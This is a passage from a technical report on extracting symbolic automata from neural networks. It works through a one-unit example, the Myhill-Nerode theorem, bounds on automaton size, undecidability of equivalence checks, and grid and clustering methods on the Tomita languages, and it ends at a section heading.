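# Extracting Symbolic Automata from Neural Networks: What Is Gained and What Is Lost

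## What it means to turn a neural network into an automaton

Automaton extraction builds a small, explicit machine that imitates a trained neural network. The networks read sequences, such as text, event logs or the moves of a game, and store what they have read in a vector, a list of real numbers. Nobody can tell from several hundred decimals why a network accepted one sequence and rejected another. An automaton reads symbols one at a time and moves between states by fixed rules. These rules fit in a table, so a person can trace a run by hand and a program can check every path. Extraction replaces the vector with such a table. The table may give different answers from the network on some inputs, or may need more rows than anyone can read, and much of the research is about the tradeoff between accuracy and size.

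Without such a tool, researchers tend to analyze only toy cases. In *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that surveys the early work, Jacobsson (2006) wondered how many published networks had only two or three hidden units because their designers wanted to plot the activity on a page.

### Two machines that read the same string

A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet, such as 0110 over the alphabet {0, 1}. A recurrent network reads a string from left to right. It starts with a fixed vector and, at each symbol, uses the same formula to compute a new vector from the previous one and the symbol. This vector, called the hidden state, stores what the network has read so far. A second formula turns the hidden state into an output, such as "accept" or "reject". Training adjusts the numbers in both formulas, which then stay fixed.

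A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads the string in the same way, but it has only finitely many states, one of which is the start state. The current state and the symbol being read determine exactly one next state. Each state is labeled "accept" or "reject", and the DFA accepts the string if the run ends in an accept state and rejects it otherwise.

Jacobsson wrote the two definitions in the same form to bring out the likeness. Each machine consists of a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a set of states, a starting state, a rule for the next state and a rule for the output. What sets the network apart is that its states are points in a space of real vectors, so it is a state machine with a continuum of possible states. The weights and the wiring do not appear in the definition at all, which is why a method devised for one kind of recurrent network often carries over to another. (On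 a physical computer each number has finitely many bits, so the continuum is really a huge finite set. A hidden state of 100 numbers at 32 bits each has 2^3200 possible bit patterns, and an automaton with one state per pattern would be exact and of no use to anyone.)

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no recurrent state. At each position, an operation called attention computes a weighted mixture of vectors for all the earlier symbols. The number of these vectors grows with the length of the string, so no single vector of fixed size serves as the state.

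A regular language is a set of strings that some DFA accepts exactly. One example is the set of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The set of strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s is not regular, because a machine would have to count without limit to recognize it. A Moore machine is a DFA whose states can carry any output label, not only accept or reject, so it can describe a network that predicts the next symbol or picks an action. In this report, "symbolic automaton" means any automaton with explicit states and transitions that stands in for a network's numerical ones. In automata theory, the term also names a narrower class of machines whose transitions carry logical predicates, such as "any number above 5", instead of single symbols.

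### A network with one unit

The smallest useful example is a network whose hidden state is a single number, h, which starts at 0. When the network reads a symbol x, which is 0 or 1, it replaces h with h/2 + x/2. It accepts the string if h is at least 0.5 at the end.

This network accepts exactly the strings that end in 1. The value h starts at 0 and stays below 1, because h/2 and h/2 + 1/2 are both below 1 whenever h is. If the last symbol is 1, the new value is h/2 + 1/2, which is at least 0.5, so the network accepts. If the last symbol is 0, the new value is h/2, which is below 0.5, so the network rejects. The network also rejects the empty string, which leaves h at 0.

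A DFA for the same language needs two states. Call them A, the start, with the label reject, and B, with the label accept. From either state, 0 leads to A and 1 leads to B. Here are both machines on the string 10110:

| Symbol read | h | Network's verdict so far | DFA state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | reject | A |
| 1 | 0.5 | accept | B |
| 0 | 0.25 | reject | A |
| 1 | 0.625 | accept | B |
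| 1 | 0.8125 | accept | B |
| 0 | 0.40625 | reject | A |

The network and the DFA classify this string and every other string the same way, but the network stores much more information. In exact arithmetic, h takes infinitely many values. For example, the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on give 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, without ever repeating. Written in binary, h is the input in reverse order after the point, so the string 10110 gives 0.01101, which is 0.40625 in decimal. h and the string's length therefore determine the whole string. The DFA keeps only one bit of this information, the last symbol, and the rest can never affect whether a string is accepted.

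### When two strings may share a state

A theorem from the 1950s, due to John Myhill and Anil Nerode, makes that last remark precise. In the smallest DFA for a language, two prefixes (beginnings of strings) lead to the same state exactly when no continuation tells them apart. A continuation tells two prefixes apart if adding it to both gives one string that is in the language and one that is not. A correct DFA must then be in different states after the two prefixes, because from a shared state it would accept both strings or reject both. If no continuation tells them apart, one state is enough for both, so the smallest DFA uses only one.

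In the one-unit network, h is 0.5 after the prefix 1 and 0.75 after 11. The network accepts both prefixes, and if the same symbols are added to each, the last one determines whether it accepts the result. No continuation distinguishes 1 from 11, so they belong in the same group. The empty continuation distinguishes 1 from 10, because the network accepts 1 and rejects 10. Every prefix falls into one of these two groups, so the automaton has two states.

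The language of even 0s and even 1s has four groups, one for each combination of odd and even. The prefixes 0 and 1, for example, differ on the continuation 0, since 00 is in the language and 10 is not. In the language of 0s followed by equally many 1s, the prefixes 0, 00, 000 and so on all differ, because each needs a different number of 1s to complete it. This language therefore has infinitely many groups, and no DFA can recognize it. By the theorem, any language is regular exactly when it has finitely many groups, and the number of groups is the size of its smallest DFA.

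Extraction concerns the language the network accepts, which may differ from the one its designers meant it to learn. Many different hidden states may be equivalent in Myhill and Nerode's sense, and an extraction method has to find out which. It cannot test every continuation, because there are infinitely many. Most methods instead assume that finitely many discrete states approximate the hidden space well enough, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explained in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Jacobsson described how, when this assumption fails, two hidden vectors that the method has grouped into one state may move to different states on the same symbol. The network is still deterministic, but its transitions between the extracted states look random. The one-unit network avoids this problem if one splits the range of h at 0.5, because each symbol sends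 all values of h to one side of the split.

### Agreement with the network, agreement with the task

Fidelity and accuracy are two measures of success that are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how often the automaton agrees with the network on inputs from a stated distribution. Accuracy is how often a model, whether the network or the automaton, gives the correct answer for the task.

Suppose somebody had trained the one-unit network to accept all strings that contain a 1. It classifies five of the eight strings of length 3 correctly and gets 010, 100 and 110 wrong. The two-state DFA makes the same three mistakes, so it has 62.5% accuracy on the task and 100% fidelity to the network.

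An extracted automaton can also classify strings more accurately than the network it came from. Jacobsson reports that C. Lee Giles and colleagues sometimes found this in their 1992 experiments, when they tested automata on new strings. A likely reason is that small errors build up in a network's hidden vector over a long string, while an automaton's discrete states don't accumulate them. This is useful to someone who wants a good classifier, but each correction is a wrong prediction of what the network will do, which matters to someone who needs to know how the network itself will behave in use.

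Published scores for extracted automata do not always measure fidelity to the network. Wang and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network on seven small regular languages, the Tomita grammars. They scored each extracted DFA by its accuracy on test strings and by whether it was identical to the correct DFA for the grammar. Both scores compare the automaton with the grammar, not with the network. If a network had learned the wrong language and the method had copied it perfectly, both scores would be lower because of the network's error. This suits the study's aim, which was to compare how well the kinds of network learn.

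Measured fidelity also depends on the stated distribution. The strings in that study had at most 16 symbols, so an automaton that first disagrees with its network on a string of 20 symbols would still show perfect fidelity. Only an argument that covers all strings, like the short one above for the one-unit network, removes this dependence.

### Symbols and subsymbols

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988), an influential essay in cognitive science, gives a reason to doubt that exact matches are common. It contrasts two ways of modelling the mind. A symbolic model stores, matches and rearranges symbols, each of which stands for something a person could name. A sub-symbolic model does arithmetic on the activity levels of single units, and it represents a concept as a pattern over many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. One of Smolensky's examples is a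 network that turns English verbs into their past tense. No single unit in it stands for the word "go", which is represented by a large pattern over fine-grained phonetic features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

Smolensky hypothesized that a complete, formal and precise description of such a system is in general feasible only at the level of the units. A description in nameable concepts covers only certain aspects of the processing, is informal, or holds only approximately. He compared this to the way classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics at large scales, and he wanted theorists to work out where the conceptual approximation holds and why. He expected it to be close where people consciously follow rules and rough for intuitive skills such as fluent speech.

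Smolensky presented this as a hypothesis about human cognition and said he was formulating it without arguing its merits. It would be false as a claim about every aspect of every network's behaviour, since a two-state DFA describes all the one-unit network's accept and reject decisions without error. But the DFA is still incomplete in his sense, because it does not give the value of h. If someone attached a different output formula to the same hidden state, say one that accepts when h is at least 0.75, the network would accept the strings ending in 11. The old DFA would then be useless, because its two states do not distinguish 1 from 11.

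Every network runs on a digital computer, so a symbolic program that reproduces it exactly already exists. Smolensky argued that the symbols in that program stand for activity levels and connection strengths, and so bring nobody closer to the concepts. An extracted automaton is somewhere between that program and a true symbolic model. It has discrete states and explicit rules, but a person has to find a meaning for a state called q7, such as "the last symbol was 1" for state B. *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review of symbolic explanations for deep learning by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, makes the related point that symbolic form alone does not guarantee that people will understand the result. Understanding also depends on the result's size, its notation, and how it names and groups its parts.

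### From nerve nets to extraction

Automata and neural networks have a common origin. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled neurons as units that either fire or stay silent, and wrote the conditions for firing as logical formulas. Networks with loops needed more powerful tools, because activity circulating in a loop may date from any time in the past. *McCulloch and Pitts' neural logical calculus*, a page of an online survey, recounts how Stephen Kleene in 1956 characterised the input sequences that bring a looped net to a given state. He called them "regular events", the forerunners of today's regular languages. In 1967 Marvin Minsky proved that any finite-state machine can be simulated by some neural net. The construction, which *Minsky's neural automata* (2002) outlines, uses one unit for each pair of state and input symbol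 and one for each output symbol. The two-state DFA above would need four units of the first kind and two of the second. In such nets a state is a pattern of units switched on and off, so the network is already a finite-state machine and there is little to extract.

The problem arose in practice when units took real values and training set the weights. Around 1990 several groups, whose work Jacobsson reviews, grouped the hidden states of trained networks by similarity and found clusters that matched the states of the grammar behind the training strings. Extraction added the transitions between clusters, which the clusters alone did not show. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1991), Giles, Miller and colleagues trained networks on small grammars over 0 and 1, using examples of accepted and rejected strings. Watrous and Kuhn's *Induction of Finite-State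 Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (1991) showed how to extract an automaton from a network trained on the same kind of material. Giles, Miller and colleagues published *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* in 1992. Jacobsson, writing in 2006, called the Giles group's method both the earliest and the most widely used.

Extraction is now one part of neural-symbolic integration, research that combines neural learning with explicit symbols and rules, either in one system or by translating between them. Stan and colleagues describe a cycle in which people put rules into a network, train it on data, and extract the revised rules for inspection or another round. Minsky's theorem belongs to the first step of that cycle, as does *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2026), which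 proves that networks of a certain design can exactly simulate a more compact kind of automaton than the DFA. Stan and colleagues included 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025, of which 79 extract symbolic knowledge from trained networks, 71 inject it during training, and 123 build systems with both neural and symbolic parts. The extraction studies cover decision trees and if-then rules as well as automata, and their number levelled off after 2020 while the other two groups grew.

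## How large an exact automaton has to be

Every recurrent network that runs on a real computer has an exact automaton. Whether anyone could read that automaton depends on the language the network accepts, and is hard to predict from the number of units.

### Counting bit patterns

The automaton with one state per bit pattern is exact because the next pattern depends only on the current pattern and the input symbol, and whether the network accepts the input depends only on the pattern. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) includes the proposition that a network with D units of k bits each has an equivalent automaton with 2^(kD) states. Eight 16-bit units give 2^128 states, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and each additional 16-bit unit multiplies the bound by 65,536.

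This is only an upper limit, because some patterns may never occur and many that do occur may be Myhill-Nerode equivalent. Suppose the one-unit network stores h with 16 binary digits after the point and drops any digit that no longer fits. Then h records the last 16 symbols and all 65,536 patterns occur, but the smallest DFA still has two states.

The bound also depends on limited precision. With exact real numbers, an equivalent finite automaton may not exist. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) gives a single unit that counts symbols by adding 1 at each step. Two such units could count the 0s and the 1s separately, and a network that accepts when the counts are equal recognizes a non-regular language. On a real computer, the counters eventually overflow. An equivalent finite automaton then exists, but it needs a separate state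 for every difference between the counts that the network can still distinguish.

### Twenty switches

The smallest DFA is sometimes as large as the bound. One example has n switches, all off at the start, and an alphabet of n symbols, each of which toggles a different switch. The language contains the strings that leave every switch on.

If two prefixes leave the switches in different settings, some continuation distinguishes them. One that toggles exactly the switches that are off after the first prefix turns every switch on in that case, but not after the second prefix. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the two prefixes therefore need different states. All 2^n settings can occur, so the smallest DFA has 2^n states. For n = 20, that is 1,048,576 states and a transition table with about 21 million entries.

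A network that can multiply needs only n units. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, distinguishes first-order networks, which add the effect of the input to the effect of the hidden state, from second-order networks, which multiply the two. In a second-order network, one unit per switch can hold −1 for off and 1 for on. The switch's own symbol multiplies the unit by −1, and every other symbol multiplies it by 1. The network accepts when the units add up to n. A single first-order threshold unit cannot toggle, because no weighted sum of state and input separates "exactly one of the two is on" from the other cases. Minsky's construction uses four units per switch instead, so a first-order network needs 80 units for 20 switches, still far fewer than a million states.

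Each unit in the second-order network needs only one bit, so the counting bound gives 2^n states. The smallest DFA has exactly that many, so no extraction method could find a smaller one.

### Several small machines instead of one list

The million states are still easy to describe. Each switch is a two-state machine that changes state on its own symbol and ignores the others. Twenty of these machines, with 40 states in total, run side by side on the same string, and the combined machine accepts when all the switches are on. *Learning Product Automata* (2017) calls this a product of Moore machines, in which every component reads every input symbol and the output combines the components' outputs. Much of the exact automaton's apparent size therefore comes from representing it as a single flat list of states.

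An alternating automaton can do the same in one machine. Some of its states are universal, meaning that a run that reaches one splits into several runs, all of which must accept. For the switches, a universal start state can branch into one two-state machine per switch, for a total of 41 states when n = 20. Dhayalkar's networks simulate automata of this kind with one neuron per state.

Several algorithms learn components directly. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) learns Moore machines for the parts of a system. *Output-decomposed Learning of Mealy Machines* (2024) learns one Mealy machine for each output. Mealy machines attach outputs to transitions instead of states. In the paper's main example, a six-state machine splits into three machines with three states each. The total rises to nine states, but each part is simpler and the algorithm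 needs fewer queries. In the worst case, one part is as large as the original.

The switches are such a case if the network reports only "accept" or "reject". Splitting by output then gives a single machine with all 2^n states. Someone would have to guess the components or look inside the network to find them.

Examining a network's activations can reveal that it tracks independent processes separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences that combined five independent random processes. Each token was one of 432 symbols and encoded the outputs of all five processes, with nothing to mark which part came from which process. A predictor that tracked the joint state of the processes would need 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need 10. After training, 11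 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the networks' activations, and the networks represented the processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control their memory) partly followed the same pattern.

These vectors encode probabilities over states, so they are not automaton states, and the researchers had built the parts into the data. Still, a flat list of joint states would be long and would describe these networks' internal layout badly. When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, the processes became correlated from the predictor's point of view, so tracking them separately lost information and made predictions worse. Even so, the networks settled on about 10 dimensions early in training and expanded only later.

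### Windows, brackets and automata that do not compress

Less artificial languages show the same gap. An n-gram model predicts the next symbol from the previous n − 1 symbols. In *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs*, Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024) point out that its automaton needs a state for every possible sequence of n − 1 symbols, while a network only has to store the current sequence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and n = 3, the automaton has 100 million states, but the network only has to store two words at 14 bits each.

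*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) studies strings of correctly matched brackets, with k types of bracket nested at most m deep. An automaton has to track which brackets are open and in what order, which takes on the order of k^m states. For k = 100,000 and m = 3, that is about 10^15 states. Earlier network constructions used roughly k^(m+1) units, or 10^20 in this case. The paper constructs an LSTM with 3m⌈log k⌉ − m units, or 150 in this case, and proves that no finite-precision design can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

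Networks are not always the smaller description. Svete and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Piotr Indyk that a network can simulate any automaton with |Q| states over an alphabet of |Σ| symbols using on the order of |Σ|√|Q| units, and that some automata require that many. With probabilities, the saving can disappear. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (Svete and Cotterell, 2023) proves that an arbitrary deterministic automaton with N states and probabilities on its transitions requires on the order of N|Σ| units.

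A network can therefore be exponentially smaller than its DFA only if the automaton has some regularity, such as independent parts, a sliding window or a stack of open brackets. Each of these has a compact notation. If a small network seems to have an enormous DFA, looking for the regularity is probably more useful than drawing the DFA.

### Transformers with very large counters

The gap can be even wider for transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues study an idealized model with "unique hard attention". At each position, an attention operation picks the position with the highest score and copies its vector, breaking ties by taking the leftmost or the rightmost. Information about order comes only from this tie-breaking and from masks that hide earlier or later positions.

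The proof starts with a counter. It uses strings of blocks, such as 0000a#0001b#0010a#, where each block contains a binary number and a letter. At each # sign, attention finds the nearest earlier # sign, and the network checks that the number has gone up by 1. If the count has to run from 0000 to 1111, an accepted string must have 16 blocks. With n bits, it must have 2^n blocks, but the network grows only polynomially with n.

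Many such sequences of blocks, written one after another, form the rows of a table. Attention can find the most recent block with the same number, which is the cell directly above, and the network can check that the two cells obey a set of rules. The rules can be chosen so that each row records one moment in the run of a Turing machine, an idealized computer with an unlimited tape. The construction uses a machine that counts through all the values of a binary number with 2^n bits. This takes at least 2^(2^n) steps, so the shortest string the transformer accepts has at least that many symbols.

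If a DFA accepts any string, it accepts one shorter than its number of states, because any string at least that long makes it visit some state twice, and one can cut out the loop. The DFA for this language therefore has more than 2^(2^n) states. At n = 5 that is over 4 billion, and at n = 7 it is over 3.4 × 10^38. The gap is doubly exponential, and it cannot grow faster than that for this model, because Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that every such transformer has an equivalent automaton of at most doubly exponential size.

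Each transformer can also be converted into a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes strings with statements like "every b comes right after an a". The formula is at most exponentially large, so it can be much shorter than the automaton. Recurrent networks need exponentially more space than the transformers on the same languages, because the counting bound requires 2^(kD) to exceed 2^(2^n), and so kD has to exceed 2^n.

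The size of the automaton affects how hard checking is. The emptiness problem is to decide whether a machine accepts any string, and the equivalence problem is to decide whether two machines accept the same strings. Algorithms can solve both in polynomial time for DFAs. For these transformers, both problems are EXPSPACE-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory, so no efficient method can work for every transformer of this kind.

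It is unclear how much of this carries over to the transformers people use, because the model leaves out softmax attention, which mixes many positions, and position encodings, which give each position its own number or vector. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct fixed-precision softmax transformers are. The model is also weaker than a recurrent network in one respect, because it recognizes only the "star-free" regular languages. These exclude the set of strings with an even number of a's, so the model cannot track whether a single switch is on or off if each a flips it.

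The size of an exact automaton also depends on how long the input can be. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) constructs transformers that simulate a given DFA and number their positions in r bits, which limits the input to 2^r − 1 symbols, or about a million when r = 20. If that limit applied to the counting transformer for n = 5, every string it accepts would be too long. A one-state DFA that rejects everything would then agree with it on every input within the limit.

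The researchers chose the weights by hand to produce the worst case, and it is not known whether training ever finds such compact solutions. Some trained networks behave much more simply. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added a little noise to recurrent networks during training. The hidden states settled into clusters that behaved like the states of a finite automaton, and the networks returned to these clusters after random disturbances.

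### What no algorithm can check

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that for one broad class of networks, no algorithm can always confirm that an extracted automaton matches the network on all strings. These networks are language models that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and compute with exact fractions of unlimited length. They give each string a weight by multiplying their predictions for successive symbols.

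With unlimited digits, a single unit can store a stack of symbols as a fraction, and a network with two such stacks can simulate any Turing machine. The proof uses a one-letter alphabet and a one-state automaton that always gives probability 1/2 to another letter and 1/2 to stopping. The network makes the same predictions as the automaton while the Turing machine it simulates is running, and changes them if the machine halts. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine. Chen and colleagues had already used the same idea to prove that it is undecidable whether two such networks are equivalent, and whether a smaller equivalent network exists.

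Several other results follow under different assumptions:

| Question about a network and an automaton | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do they give every string the same weight? | ReLU, exact fractions | Undecidable |
| How far apart are they, by any distance measure? | ReLU, exact fractions | No algorithm can compute it |
| Does any string accepted by a DFA get a weight above a cutoff? | ReLU, exact fractions | Undecidable |
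| Do they agree on all strings up to a given length? | ReLU, exact fractions | EXP-hard |
| Does their largest difference on any one string exceed c? | The network's probabilities sum to 1 | Decidable |
| Does it exceed c on strings up to a given length? | The same, even with finite precision | NP-hard |

An EXP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm either, unless P = NP.

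A simple algorithm solves the decidable case. It lists all strings one by one and answers "yes" if the two probabilities ever differ by more than c. Once the listed strings account for more than 1 − c of the probability in both models, every remaining string has a probability below c in both, so the algorithm answers "no". This can take very long, and it relies on the probabilities summing to 1. Chen and colleagues prove that whether a ReLU network meets this condition is undecidable, and they give a two-layer network at a local optimum of training that fails it.

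All the difficulty in the NP-hardness proof comes from the probabilistic automaton, which can follow many paths for the same string. The network in the proof has two units and no memory, so the result is less of a problem for networks than it looks. The proof does not cover deterministic automata.

The undecidability results do not apply to a network with k-bit numbers that accepts or rejects strings. A program can run the network and a DFA side by side and visit every reachable pair of hidden state and DFA state. If one accepts a string that the other rejects, the program has found a counterexample. If it checks every pair without finding one, the two are equivalent. The twenty switches give about a million pairs, which a program can easily check. Eight units at 16 bits could give 3.4 × 10^38 or more, so researchers usually rely on samples or on proofs about restricted sets of inputs.

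### Choosing the kind of automaton

The kind of automaton to extract depends mainly on what the network outputs and on what it has to remember.

A DFA suits a network that accepts or rejects its input. It's the easiest target to check, and I would start with it even for a network that outputs a score, as long as all that matters is whether the score passes a cutoff.

A Moore machine suits a network that picks one of several labels or actions. Finer labels can add states but never remove them. If the one-unit network also output whether h is at least 0.75, the machine would need three states. One would be for strings that end in 11, one for other strings that end in 1, and one for the rest.

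**A weighted automaton** suits a network whose probabilities or scores matter in themselves. In the deterministic kind, each symbol leads to one next state, so a person can still trace a run. Chen and colleagues note that algorithms can compare two of these automata, or minimize one, in polynomial time. The general kind can be far smaller, but it is harder to read. In Marzouk's definition, its state is a vector of real numbers, which each symbol multiplies by a matrix. The two-entry vector (h, 1), for example, is enough to reproduce the exact value of h in the one-unit network, which the two-state DFA discards, but the state is then continuous again.

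**A machine with a counter or a stack** suits a network that counts or matches brackets. A typical sign of such a network is that the DFA keeps gaining states as the test strings get longer or more deeply nested. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite Gail Weiss and colleagues' finding that LSTMs can act as counter machines in practice, so a counter is a natural candidate for LSTMs. For brackets, the rules "push each opening bracket" and "pop it when the matching bracket arrives" replace a separate state for every possible stack. Svete and colleagues prove that probabilistic machines with a bounded stack describe exactly the same distributions as probabilistic finite automata. Up to a fixed depth, then, the stack shortens the description without changing what it can express. Beyond that depth, the stack machine and the finite automaton differ, and only tests on more deeply nested strings can show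 whether the network follows the stack's rule or stops at some limit.

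## Building states by grouping the network's activations

The earliest extraction methods group nearby hidden states of the network and treat each group as one state of the automaton. This relies on the assumption that hidden states lie close together if they lead to the same outputs whatever input follows, which Marzouk calls the clustering hypothesis. It seems to hold for some trained networks and not for others. Even where it holds, a badly placed boundary between two groups can introduce errors into the automaton.

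### From hidden states to a table

A partition divides the space of hidden states into regions, each of which becomes one state of the automaton. Most methods follow roughly these steps:

1. Run a set of strings through the trained network and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Partition the space so that every recorded hidden state belongs to one region.
3. Choose one hidden state in each region to represent it.
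4. Feed every symbol of the alphabet to the network from each representative. The region where the new hidden state lands is the automaton's next state.
5. Label each state with the network's verdict on its representative, and make the region that contains the network's initial hidden state the start state.
6. Minimise the automaton by merging all states that no continuation can tell apart. This makes the table shorter and leaves the language unchanged.

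Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units this gives q^N regions, or 100 million for eight units and q = 10, but their search covers only the regions it reaches. It starts at the initial hidden state and tries each symbol in turn. When a symbol leads into a new region, that region becomes a state, represented from then on by the first vector to reach it. When a symbol leads into a region already visited, the search records the transition and goes no further along that path. It ends when every state has a transition for every symbol. In their worked example, with two units and q = 3, the search reaches six of the nine regions. The resulting six-state automaton accepts exactly the strings without three consecutive 0s, and minimising it gives the smallest DFA for that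 language.

### Two, three and four regions

The one-unit network is small enough to work through by hand. Two equal regions meet at h = 0.5. The search starts at h = 0, in the lower region. Reading 0 leaves h at 0, and reading 1 takes it to 0.5, which becomes the representative of the upper region. From 0.5, reading 0 takes h to 0.25, in the lower region, and reading 1 takes it to 0.75, in the upper region. These transitions give the exact two-state DFA.

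With three equal regions, the same search gives this table:

| State | Region of h | Representative | Label | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0 to 1/3 | 0 | reject | 0, so A | 0.5, so B |
| B | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.5 | accept | 0.25, so A | 0.75, so C |
| C | 2/3 to 1 | 0.75 | accept | 0.375, so B | 0.875, so C |

On the string 110, this automaton moves from A to B, then to C, then back to B, and accepts. The network ends at h = 0.375 and rejects. The automaton gives 0.375 the same label as 0.5, which the network accepts, because both values are in the middle region. Choosing a different representative would not help, because the network accepts about half of the strings that end in this region, so either label would be wrong for about half of them. On long random strings, h is about equally likely to end anywhere between 0 and 1, so the automaton is wrong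 about one time in six, whenever h ends between 1/3 and 1/2.

Using more regions does not always make the extracted DFA more accurate. Four equal regions again give the exact DFA. Their representatives are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the network rejects at the lower two and accepts at the upper two. From every region, 0 leads to a rejecting region and 1 to an accepting one, so minimisation leaves two states. With five regions, the DFA classifies 110 correctly but wrongly accepts 1110, for which h is 0.4375. In general, any even number of equal regions gives the exact DFA, while any odd number q gives one that misclassifies about one in 2q long random strings. The DFA from 101 regions is therefore wrong on about one such string in 202, while the DFA from two regions makes no mistakes.

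A proposition in Blair and Pollack's *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (1995) explains the pattern. The automaton is exact if no region mixes accepting and rejecting hidden states and each symbol sends all of a region into a single region. The automaton starts in the state whose region contains the network's initial hidden state, and each symbol moves the automaton and the network to the same region. They are therefore in the same region when the string ends, and since all hidden states there are accepting or all are rejecting, the automaton and the network classify the string the same way. For the one-unit network, any number of equal regions satisfies the condition on transitions, but only an even number puts a boundary at 0.5, which the condition on labels requires.

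The proposition also suggests how to find a good partition. Blair and Pollack begin with two regions, the accepting hidden states and the rejecting ones. If a symbol sends parts of one region to different regions, they split that region accordingly, and repeat this until no region needs splitting. The procedure stops before the first split for the one-unit network, but it would never stop for a network whose language is not regular.

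### The Tomita languages

Most experiments on extraction use seven regular languages over 0 and 1 that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982. The correct automaton for each is known and small, so researchers can compare it directly with the one they extract.

| Language | Strings it contains | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | Every odd run of 1s is followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
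| 4 | No three consecutive 0s | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | The number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any of the four runs may be empty | 5 |

The counts include a "dead" state, a rejecting state that no symbol leads out of. Some papers leave it out and report one fewer state for languages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. Language 5 is among the hardest for networks to learn. Changing any one symbol of an accepted string turns it into a rejected one, so the network cannot ignore any part of the input.

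Blair and Pollack trained networks with two hidden units on Tomita's own example strings. A computer cannot split a continuous space exactly, so they replaced the space of activations with a grid, first of 200 × 200 points and then of 500 × 500. If a network really behaves like a finite automaton, the number of extracted states should stabilize as the grid gets finer. For language 1, the number of states was two on both grids. For language 6, it grew from 7,123 to 39,200, although the network classified every training string correctly. The numbers for languages 2, 3, 4 and 7 grew in the same way. This growth is strong evidence, though not proof, that these networks had fitted the examples with non-regular languages.

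More training made two of these networks regular. The network for language 4 still gave more than 2,500 states after 371 epochs (passes through the training data). One epoch later, its weights had moved a distance of only 0.004, and the method extracted the correct four-state automaton. The network for language 6 also became regular, but those for languages 2, 3 and 7 had not become regular after 10,000 epochs. The hidden states of the network for language 5 formed no visible clusters, yet the finer grid produced an automaton with only seven states.

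*State-space partition methods* (2002), a page of an online survey, described this method as the only known way of extracting an automaton that tests whether a network behaves like a finite automaton before describing it as one. But the number of grid points makes the method impractical for large networks. At the finer resolution, two units need 250,000 points, and ten would need about 10^27.

### Clusters in place of a grid

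Clustering algorithms place regions where the recorded hidden states lie. The most common, k-means, starts with K centres in the space, assigns each recorded vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This produces K regions, however many units the network has.

A self-organising map also uses centres, but links them in a fixed pattern and arranges them so that linked centres lie close together in the space of hidden states. In *Learning and Extracting Initial Mealy Automata with a Modular Neural Network Model* (1995), Tiňo and Šajda used a star-shaped map to extract machines that translate one string into another. According to *Using Kohonen's self-organizing maps* (2002), another page of the same survey, Tiňo and Šajda then reworked the transitions until each state had only one next state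 per symbol.

Such repairs deal with the problem Jacobsson described, in which vectors from one cluster move to different clusters on the same symbol. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) count the observed transitions and keep the most frequent one for each state and symbol. This can produce a correct DFA even when the partition is slightly wrong. Suppose we run k-means with K = 2 on the one-unit network's values for the eight strings of length 3, which are 0, 0.125 and so on up to 0.875. The centres are 0.1875 and 0.6875, so the dividing line is at 0.4375. The string 11110 leaves h at 0.46875, which is on the accepting side although the network rejects the string. But most values in the upper cluster move to the lower one on reading 0, so the most frequent transition is the correct one and the DFA is exact.

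### How many regions

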